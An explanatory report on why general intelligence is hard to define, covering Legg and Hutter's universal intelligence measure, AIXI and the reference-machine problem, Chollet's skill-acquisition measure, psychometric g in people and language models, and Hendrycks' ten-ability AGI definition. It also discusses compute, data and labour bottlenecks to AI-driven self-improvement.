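# Why general intelligence is hard to define, and whether AI systems can overcome bottlenecks in their own progress

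## What do the two questions mean?

This report covers two questions: what would make an AI system generally intelligent, and can AI systems overcome the limits on their own progress? General intelligence is competence, or the ability to gain competence, across a very wide range of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that has general intelligence under some stated definition, often one that uses people as the standard. Definitions differ, so the same system can qualify under one and not another. Researchers also disagree about how far progress in AI can go. Building AI systems takes data, computer chips and human researchers' labour, and a shortage of any of these could slow the work. On one view, AI systems will overcome such shortages by producing their own training data or by improving the methods used to build AI.

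The term AGI spread among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt that their colleagues had settled for single tasks, and they wanted the field to return to machines with broad abilities. Business leaders later adopted the term. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that it had. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, so nobody can check their claims as stated.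 Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI systems met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lack abilities that others require.

### Skill and adaptive learning

Suppose two people arrive in Hungary. One has memorised a phrasebook and can book a room, order soup and buy a train ticket in correct Hungarian. The other knows no Hungarian but learns languages quickly. On the first day, the person who memorised the phrasebook gets more done, as long as the replies are ones the book contains. After six months, the quick learner will probably speak better Hungarian. If both then move to Finland, the phrasebook is no help, but the quick learner still has the advantage of learning languages quickly.

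Skill is how well a person or system performs a given task now, regardless of how they acquired the ability. Adaptive learning is gaining a new skill from new experience, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also includes learning through study and instruction. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallised intelligence, roughly accumulated knowledge, and fluid intelligence, the capacity to deal with new problems. Schools may make this distinction too, since *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) claims that people more often call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts.

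The AI researcher François Chollet gave the standard statement of the distinction for machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a system's skill at a task depends heavily on what its designers built in, which he calls priors, and on how much experience it has had, as well as on its intelligence. With unlimited priors or unlimited training data, developers can give a system as much skill as they like. A high score therefore doesn't show how far the system could go beyond what it has already encountered.

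He uses chess as an example. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and most likely has a general ability to learn that would apply to other things too. This inference fails for a chess program, because its skill may come from its programmers' intelligence, and it may be unable to learn anything else.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) adds a practical point in favour of definitions based on learning, which is that they come with a measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. This measure is ambiguous because speed can be counted in different units. A system that needs a million example sentences but reads them in an hour is fast if we measure time, but slow if we count examples. Chollet's definition is based on experience, and he treats efficiency in computation, time and energy separately. Current models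 do badly when measured by the number of examples they need. The philosopher Raphaël Millière told Scienceline (2026) that they need enormous amounts of data to learn things that people learn from very few examples.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between units are the model's weights. Developers arrive at the weights in stages rather than writing them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, describes these stages.

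In pre-training, the model processes a vast collection of text and learns to predict the next word. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly to improve its predictions. Predicting well requires knowledge of grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

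Developers then refine the model through post-training. They may train it further on selected examples from one field, such as medicine. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some process scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores are sometimes based on the preferences of human raters. In mathematics and programming, they can often come from a verifier, which is anything that checks whether an answer is right, such as a test suite that runs the model's code.

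Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window or web search, and release it. Most models' weights stay fixed while people use them. ChatGPT, for example, does not update its core weights directly from what users type, as Scienceline reports. Developers issue updates, often after further training, and laboratories are trying alternatives to fixed weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an unreplicated preprint in which a model edited some of its own weights.

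A model with fixed weights can still adapt to examples or instructions in its current input, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a user pastes a short grammar of a rare language into a conversation, the model may be able to use it to do some translation. Unless some other software stores the grammar, a new conversation starts without it. The word "learning" therefore covers both training, which is slow and lasting and requires huge amounts of data, and in-context learning, which is quick and temporary.

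### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers that anyone can use to score a system. Chollet credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because they are easy to repeat and the same for everyone. He also writes that when people aim for the score itself, as in the machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, the winning models are often too specialised to be any use on the real problem behind the contest.

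Language models are also hard to test because of contamination, which means that the test questions, or close copies of them, may be in the training data. The phrasebook owner would get full marks in an exam that took its questions from the phrasebook. Mitchell makes the same complaint about giving AI systems the bar exam and other tests for people, since a good score could come from repeating training data rather than from flexible ability. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do other things that lawyers do, but this has to be shown separately for a machine.

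Test designers can respond by writing new problems and keeping them secret, or by testing learning directly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. The score depends partly on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation says a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles with fixed rules leave out much of the complexity of the real world.

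### Three uses of computing power

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Developers use training compute to build a model and experimental compute to test research ideas, usually in smaller trial runs before the expensive final run. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, whether it is answering a customer or working as an automated researcher inside the company.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of the models it released took 9.6% of that. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclose their spending. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data (training data that a model produces), and models that were never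 released. Three companies are a small sample and the estimates have wide error bars, but the estimated share is below a quarter for all three. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute. No company publishes how much inference compute it now devotes to automated research, so the amount is unknown.

The distinction matters for any argument about AI improving itself, because a system with excellent research ideas still needs compute to test them.

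### Bottlenecks and the ways past them

A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity limits progress even when everything else improves. If a bakery's staff can shape 200 loaves an hour but its only oven can bake 100, the bakery's hourly output is the smaller number, 100. Doubling the staff doesn't change that. Adding a second oven instead raises output to 200, but a third adds nothing because the staff can shape only 200.

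The example is extreme in that the inputs cannot stand in for each other at all. Economists call inputs complementary to the extent that each is useful only together with the other, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this the test of whether an input can become a bottleneck. They also give a case in which the limit comes on gradually. Let a job consist of two necessary steps whose compute costs add up. If *A₁* and *A₂* are the efficiencies of the steps, the overall efficiency *A* follows from

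1/*A* = 1/*A₁* + 1/*A₂*.

When both steps have an efficiency of 2, *A* is 1. If an AI system then makes one step ten times as efficient, *A* rises to about 1.8. Even if it makes that step infinitely efficient, *A* only reaches 2, so the efficiency of the whole job doubles.

For AI development, Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and all three kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks. They include labour because AI agents may help with some parts of research but not with others, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

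The baker with too little oven space can buy another oven, bake smaller loaves that are done sooner, or make flatbread on a griddle. In general, one can get more of the scarce input, need less of it, or replace it with something else. AI developers do all of these:

- **Getting more.** OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its budget for 2025, by Epoch AI's account.
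- **Needing less.** Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. This concerns one old and modest level of text prediction, and savings on newer abilities may differ.
- **Replacing.** Post-training used to depend on large amounts of human labour, and synthetic data has taken over some of that work.

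It also matters who removed the bottleneck. People raised the money for OpenAI's chips, and for most of the period from 2019 to 2026 human researchers found ways to make training more efficient. Counting those gains as evidence that AI systems overcome their own limits would be like crediting the chess program with its programmers' intelligence. Synthetic data is a better candidate for such evidence because a model produces it, though people still decide what to generate and keep.

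### Why the questions belong together

The definition of general intelligence determines what counts as progress. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten times as many exam questions and its exam results improve. Under a definition based on performance, the model has moved closer to general intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, which is based on acquiring skills, it may not have moved at all, because the higher results took more training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a risk with each kind of definition. One based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet it, and one based on acquiring skills may be so narrow that it measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

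The ability to learn also affects whether a system can overcome its own bottlenecks. A system needs only skill to apply a known solution. But if nobody has found a solution, its training data won't contain one, so it has to work one out from the results of its own attempts.

But the connection is looser than this suggests. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and making training more efficient may largely be a problem of that sort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI systems get rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. And even a system that learned anything quickly would still have to wait for someone to build chips and power stations.

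Both questions need restating before evidence can address them. The question about general intelligence becomes how well a system performs, under a stated definition and over a stated range of tasks, and how much new experience it needs to reach a given level on tasks its training did not cover. Benchmark scores provide evidence about performance. Measuring how much experience a system needs requires tests on unfamiliar tasks, a record of how much help and practice the system had, and preferably people attempting the same tasks under the same conditions.

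The modest version of the question about limits on progress is which input is scarce, and whether the AI system's own work relieves the shortage by more than people could manage without it. An experiment can answer that for one bottleneck at a time. The ambitious version concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help more. The question is whether progress would keep speeding up if the supply of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. On their calibration, it would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their back-of-the-envelope estimate for the period since coding agents came into use is about 9%, based on reports of how much AI speeds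 up engineers, and they think it has been rising.

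## Can intelligence be defined by a formula?

People can disagree about whether a system meets a definition written in ordinary words. A formula could settle the disagreement if it gave every system a number that somebody could calculate. The two main proposals measure different things. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) adds up how much a system achieves across all possible tasks. Chollet's 2019 formula measures how efficiently a system turns knowledge and practice into new skills.

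### Adding up rewards

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who have both since worked at Google DeepMind, collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two 50-cent coins and keeps both coins after a correct guess. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the coins as they land are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they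 are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. Legg and Hutter think practically any game, problem or test fits this scheme.

Their formula is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), with the sum running over every environment *μ* in *E*.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far.
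- *μ* is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
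- *Υ*(*π*) is the agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero over and over. A long string of random digits usually has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt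 to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that there are only two environments and two agents:

| | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Environment 2 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Agent A scores 0.8/4 + 0.2/32, or about 0.206. Agent B scores 0.6/4 + 1.0/32, or about 0.181. A ranks higher, although B has the higher unweighted average, 0.8 to 0.5. B's perfect result in the second environment adds little to its score because that environment is complex.

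The same effect gives Deep Blue a very low score. It would earn a high reward at chess, but it can't do anything else, and chess has a small weight because it is a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards. Nine times out of ten the program takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess but learn simple regularities in a great many other environments, so it has higher universal intelligence. A version that also remembers its last two moves does better still, for instance in a game that rewards the agent only for doing the opposite of what it did before. These rankings come from reasoning about the formula, since nobody can calculate the scores. Legg and Hutter write that for more complex agents, it is usually difficult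 to prove which of two has more universal intelligence.

### AIXI, the highest scorer

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and initially gives each one a probability proportional to its weight, 2^(−*K*(*μ*)). After every observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probabilities of hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the others. Before every action, it considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

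In the example with two environments, an agent that earned 1.0 in both would score about 0.281. Even AIXI might score less, because it would first have to find out which environment it was in, and an action that earns reward in one may reduce it in the other. AIXI has the highest weighted total, but it doesn't get the highest reward in each environment. An agent that starts out knowing a lot about the Earth will do better here. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one driven by AIXI, which would have to learn about roads from scratch, although a car company's software would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

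No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate *K* in general. If a program describes an environment, *K* is at most the length of that program. To show that it is the shortest, one would have to run all the shorter programs and check that none gives the same result. Some of them will still be running after a year, and may never stop. Computer scientists have proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, which is known as the halting problem. So there may always be a shorter program that nobody has recognised.

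### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore measure length on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but they have to choose one of infinitely many. For some purposes the choice hardly matters, because any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length. Changing machines therefore adds at most a constant number of bits to *K*. If the translator is 1,000 bits long and the file is a billion bits long, the difference is negligible.

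In the formula for universal intelligence, however, *K* is in the exponent, so each bit of difference can double or halve a weight. Suppose another reference machine swaps the complexities in the example, so that the first environment has complexity 5 and the second has complexity 2. Agent A now scores 0.8/32 + 0.2/4, or 0.075, and agent B scores 0.6/32 + 1.0/4, or about 0.269. B now scores higher, although neither agent has changed and each complexity has changed by only three bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that agents' ranking can depend on the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

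Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of machine can change an agent's score. Some machines give an extremely large weight to an environment that never rewards an agent whose first action is the same as AIXI's, and gives the maximum reward to any other agent. On such a machine's scale, AIXI scores close to 0 and many trivial agents score close to 1.

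AIXI's starting probabilities also come from a reference machine, and Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice of machine can lock AIXI into any policy that a computer can follow. If the policy is to do nothing, for example, some machine gives a very high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but cuts off all reward forever as soon as it does anything else. With those starting probabilities, AIXI will go on doing nothing unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never discovers that it is in an ordinary world, because everything it observes while doing nothing fits both worlds equally well. If the policy is instead to predict a series of bits by a method that gets only every third one right, AIXI will get a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

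An AIXI of this kind can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine's scale. Conversely, any policy that a computer can follow, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine's scale. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is the best agent only relative to a choice of machine. Hutter himself invented AIXI and helped to invent the measure.

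Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule out the bad ones as contrived, although Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. One suggestion is to admit only machines with short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard. This requirement may not exclude many bad machines, either. Suppose a machine locks AIXI into a policy for as long as AIXI expects that policy to bring a reward above one thousandth. By Leike and Hutter's bound, this machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, though translation in the other direction takes more.

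Making AIXI explore more can help it overcome bad starting probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. However, Leike and Hutter describe one exploring agent that has to take actions it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Exploration also improves only the agent, so scores on the measure would still depend on the machine.

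### AGI and superintelligence on one scale

The measure still has a use in arguments about the future of AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, published in June, use it to put human-level AI and artificial superintelligence (ASI) on a single scale. Both inventors of the measure are among the 14 authors. The scale has three landmarks:

- **AGI** is a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks.
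- **ASI** is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. As a rough guide, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. A system such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, doesn't count.
- **Universal AI** is AIXI, the end of the scale, which real systems can approach but never reach.

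Genewein and colleagues don't calculate a score for any of these, and they state that their use of the measure is "not literal". They use it to argue that intelligence is a continuum, that the human level has no special position on it, and that one can ask what happens as the range of tasks widens. This lets them avoid naming an exact threshold for AGI or ASI. The formula does little to place either on the continuum, because both are defined by comparison with people. Only AIXI's position comes from the formula, and it depends on the choice of reference machine. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant, but they grant that it may matter in practice.

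They also explain how to compare AIXI with a language model. AIXI is a method of learning, so its counterpart is the model's architecture together with its training method. To compare AIXI with a trained model, one would first have to give it the same training data. The more specialised method may still do better on a single benchmark, but AIXI is bound to overtake it eventually as the set of tasks gets broader.

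Genewein and colleagues also see some reason in the theory to think that present methods could achieve a great deal. They regard pre-training as a limited approximation of how AIXI predicts its environment, to which planning and decision-making would have to be added. They call this argument incomplete and inconclusive, and they list learning after training, very long tasks and reliable planning among the weaknesses of today's models.

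An obvious objection is that most computable environments interest no one. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

### Efficiency at gaining skills

Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence, partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no method beats the others on average across all possible problems. A measure of intelligence therefore needs a stated range of tasks, which he calls its scope. He recommends the tasks that matter to people, because he thinks they are the only range we can assess meaningfully.

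He also departs from Legg and Hutter by not counting skill itself as intelligence, because a developer can increase a program's skill just by adding data. For example, a program could play a video game using a large table of situations, each stored with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and makes that situation's move. Since the developer can generate as much gameplay as they like, they can fill the table until nearly every situation has a close match and the program plays as well as they want. But the program doesn't get better at dealing with anything unfamiliar, because that depends only on its rule for judging similarity, which doesn't change as the table grows.

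Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but only in a restricted version of the game with 16 of its more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. In 2019 Chollet thought neural networks in general worked much like the table. His definition doesn't depend on that judgement, which was about the systems of the time.

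He separates the system that learns from the program it produces, attributing intelligence to the system and skill to the program. A training algorithm that can learn many games is an "intelligent system" in his terms, and the finished network that plays one game is a "skill program".

He measures the system using three quantities, each expressed as a fraction of the length of the solution. The solution is the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill at the task.

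- **Priors** (*P*) are the part of the solution that the system contains before it starts to practise. If the solution is 100 bits long and the system's starting state supplies 20 of them, *P* is 0.2.
- **Experience** (*E*) is the relevant and new information that the system receives during practice, added up over all the steps. Repetition costs a fast learner nothing, because the information is no longer new to it. A slow learner that needs to see the same thing many times has it counted each time.
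- **Generalisation difficulty** (*GD*) is the part of the solution that would still be missing if one had the system's starting state and the simplest program that handles all the practice cases. It is zero if that simplest program also handles the test.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". One of the simplest rules that fit them labels only positive numbers "true". This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for new situations can require keeping information that wasn't needed for past ones. This is compatible with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, despite the apparent conflict, because they apply it to hypotheses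 about how the world works, while Chollet is discussing programs for responding to the world.

The formula for intelligence over a scope is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ].

Here *θ* is the skill the task requires, and *ω* is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. *C* is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of practice, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that often fails to reach it scores lower.

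The fraction *GD*/(*P* + *E*) is the core of the formula. Suppose that three systems reach the same skill at one task, so a benchmark of skill would score them equally. Each has a single possible curriculum, and *ω* × *θ* is 1. The first has priors of 0.2, experience of 0.8 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, so it scores 0.4/1.0, or 0.4. The second is the same except that it learns more slowly and needs experience of 1.8, so it scores 0.4/2.0, or 0.2. The developers of the third built in nearly the whole solution, so its priors are 0.9 and its experience is 0.1. The denominator is again 1.0, but because nine tenths of the solution was there from the start, the generalisation difficulty is at most 0.1, and so is the score.

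Chollet offers this definition as a useful one for research on flexible AI, not as the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) takes a similar view. It questions whether efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence.

### From formula to test

Universal intelligence measures breadth and partly measures learning, because an agent loses reward while it is working out what to do. But it ignores how the agent acquired its abilities. Legg and Hutter discuss an impossibly large table that holds a good response to every situation, and they would call it intelligent if it performed well. The same table would get a very low score under Chollet's formula, because it had the answers from the start.

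Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition, not a practical test, since nobody can calculate *K* or try an agent in infinitely many environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test that avoids both problems by sampling. They randomly generated programs in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Each extra bit halves the odds of generating a program, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone calculating *K*. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample. Because some programs never stop, they allowed each one 1,000 computation steps per turn and discarded those that needed more. About 90% stayed within the limit.

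The tester must still choose a reference machine, and that choice affects what the test measures. Legg and Veness explain that a very simple language such as BF favours small abstract and logical puzzles, like some of those in IQ tests. Lisp, which is built around lists, would favour environments that lists can describe compactly. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would be closer to the real world but much harder to develop. Legg and Veness argue that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score well on any machine if they could practise on sample environments before the test. They expect the choice to matter for the limited agents that people can build, though perhaps not enough to make the test useless.

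Chollet's formula distinguishes efficient learning from skill that a developer has supplied through built-in knowledge or training data, but it has the same mathematical problem as universal intelligence, because all three of its quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs. Measuring how much of a task's solution a system already had also requires knowing the solution. For a language model, this measurement would mean working out how much of its vast training text is relevant to the task.

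Chollet agrees that fully measuring prior knowledge is impractical. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, giving them the same tasks, and counting how much practice each one needs to reach the same level of skill. To include people in the comparison, he would limit the assumed knowledge to what humans seem to be born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He designed the first ARC test along these lines. He regards assumptions about how to learn as part of intelligence itself, so he would not count them as prior knowledge. He concedes that the line between knowing something and knowing how to learn is partly subjective, so two careful testers could draw it differently and get different results for the same system.

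## Can general intelligence be defined by what people can do?

Legg and Hutter's formula and Chollet's both depend on quantities that nobody can calculate. It is much easier to give a person and a machine the same test and compare the results, and most definitions of AGI rely on such a comparison. A definition of this kind has to specify which people to compare the machine with, which tasks to use, and whether the ability to learn counts.

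### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A positive correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic scores means that people with larger vocabularies tend to be better at arithmetic, and a correlation of 0 means there is no such tendency. Correlations between mental tests are nearly always positive. Spearman inferred that a single general factor, *g*, contributes to performance on all the tests.

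Nobody can observe *g* directly, so psychologists estimate it from the correlations. One method, principal component analysis, puts all the scores on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of them that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first component. If *K* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, and *r* isn't negative, the first component's share of the total variation is

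(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*.

For five tests, the share is 20% if they are unrelated, 52% if the correlations are all 0.4, and 100% if the correlations are perfect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it is typically 40–60% among people.

The share shows how much the tests have in common, but not why. Spearman imagined a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that scores would correlate without any such energy if each test used many small mental processes and any two tests shared some of them. A third theory is that abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more mathematics from books. Krakauer therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that is supposed to cause it. The pattern is well established and helps predict exam results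 and job performance, but its cause is still disputed.

Psychologists also found that some tests correlate more strongly with each other than *g* alone would explain. In 1993 John Carroll reviewed the existing studies and arranged abilities in three layers. He put *g* at the top and broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge, below it. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as finding the rule behind a pattern. This arrangement, combined with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, became the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals came to follow this model, explicitly or implicitly.

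All of this concerns differences among people, and machines may differ from one another in other ways. Children who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at reading, but a pocket calculator is excellent at arithmetic and can't read. People have similar brains and grow up learning many things at once, whereas a developer can build a machine for a single purpose. Whether a general factor exists among AI systems is therefore a separate question, and the answer may depend on which systems and tests researchers include.

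### A general factor in language models

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, looked for such a factor by treating language models as test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, from GPT-2 to Gemini 3 Pro. More than half of the possible scores were missing, because early models came out before the newer benchmarks existed and developers no longer report scores on the older ones.

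His main analysis covered the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short computer programs) and GPQA Diamond (advanced science). The first component explained 90% of the variation in scores, far more than is usual among people.

Part of this comes from progress over time. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which makes scores on any two benchmarks correlate. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement by release date, the share fell to 77%. The remaining correlations could have several causes, since the models have similar designs, their training texts overlap, and laboratories try to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

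The factor also seems to have weakened. It explained 92% of the variation on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer thinks that laboratories all trained larger models on more data at first, then began to specialise, for example in programming or long chains of reasoning. But seven models are very few for estimating correlations among five tests. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and models' scores differ less as more of them approach full marks, which can weaken correlations by itself. For the period from September 2024, he reports 64%, based on only four models and four benchmarks, and he treats an apparent second factor as unconfirmed.

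He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. Once he removes it, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks are negative, and the average is −0.24. However, removing the factor produces negative correlations even without trade-offs. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it leaves roughly the difference between each score and the model's average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. For five benchmarks with equal weights and equal correlations, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25.

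Even a very strong factor would show only that models which do better on one benchmark do better on the others. That could be true of a group of models that are all weak, so it wouldn't show that any of them is an AGI. The pattern includes both Llama 2 70B Chat, which has the lowest score on the factor, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which has the highest. A definition of AGI based on human ability also has to state what a system must be able to do and how well.

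### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They adapt ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and give each one 10 points, so that AGI corresponds to 100. They don't give extra weight to reasoning, although it predicts people's results on other mental tests well, because the same may not be true of AI systems. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025):

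| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory (holding information in mind) | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

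These scores don't cover any model from 2026. When Hendrycks and colleagues published them in October 2025, they thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100 within a year.

The well-educated adult in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is unusually accomplished. To get full marks for mathematics, a system has to solve competition problems as well as calculus problems. In one set of pattern puzzles, it has to reach the 90th percentile of people for full marks, so most educated adults would lose points. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on their list, which is more than a college degree requires. The list leaves out physical skills and the specialised knowledge that particular jobs need.

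The test measures learning mainly as long-term memory storage, which is worth 10 of the 100 points. The tester gives the system something new, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story or an invented cipher. After the equivalent of at least 48 hours of other experience, the tester asks about it in a new session, with web search and other external tools switched off. Both models scored zero on every part of this. Another point is for adaptation, which means using feedback to work out an unstated card-sorting rule and noticing when the rule changes. Neither model earned it. These 11 points are the only ones that directly test learning over time or from feedback, so a system that failed all of them could still score 89.

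Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Developers can partly make up for the missing memory by putting a lot of earlier material into the model's input, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this is expensive and doesn't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

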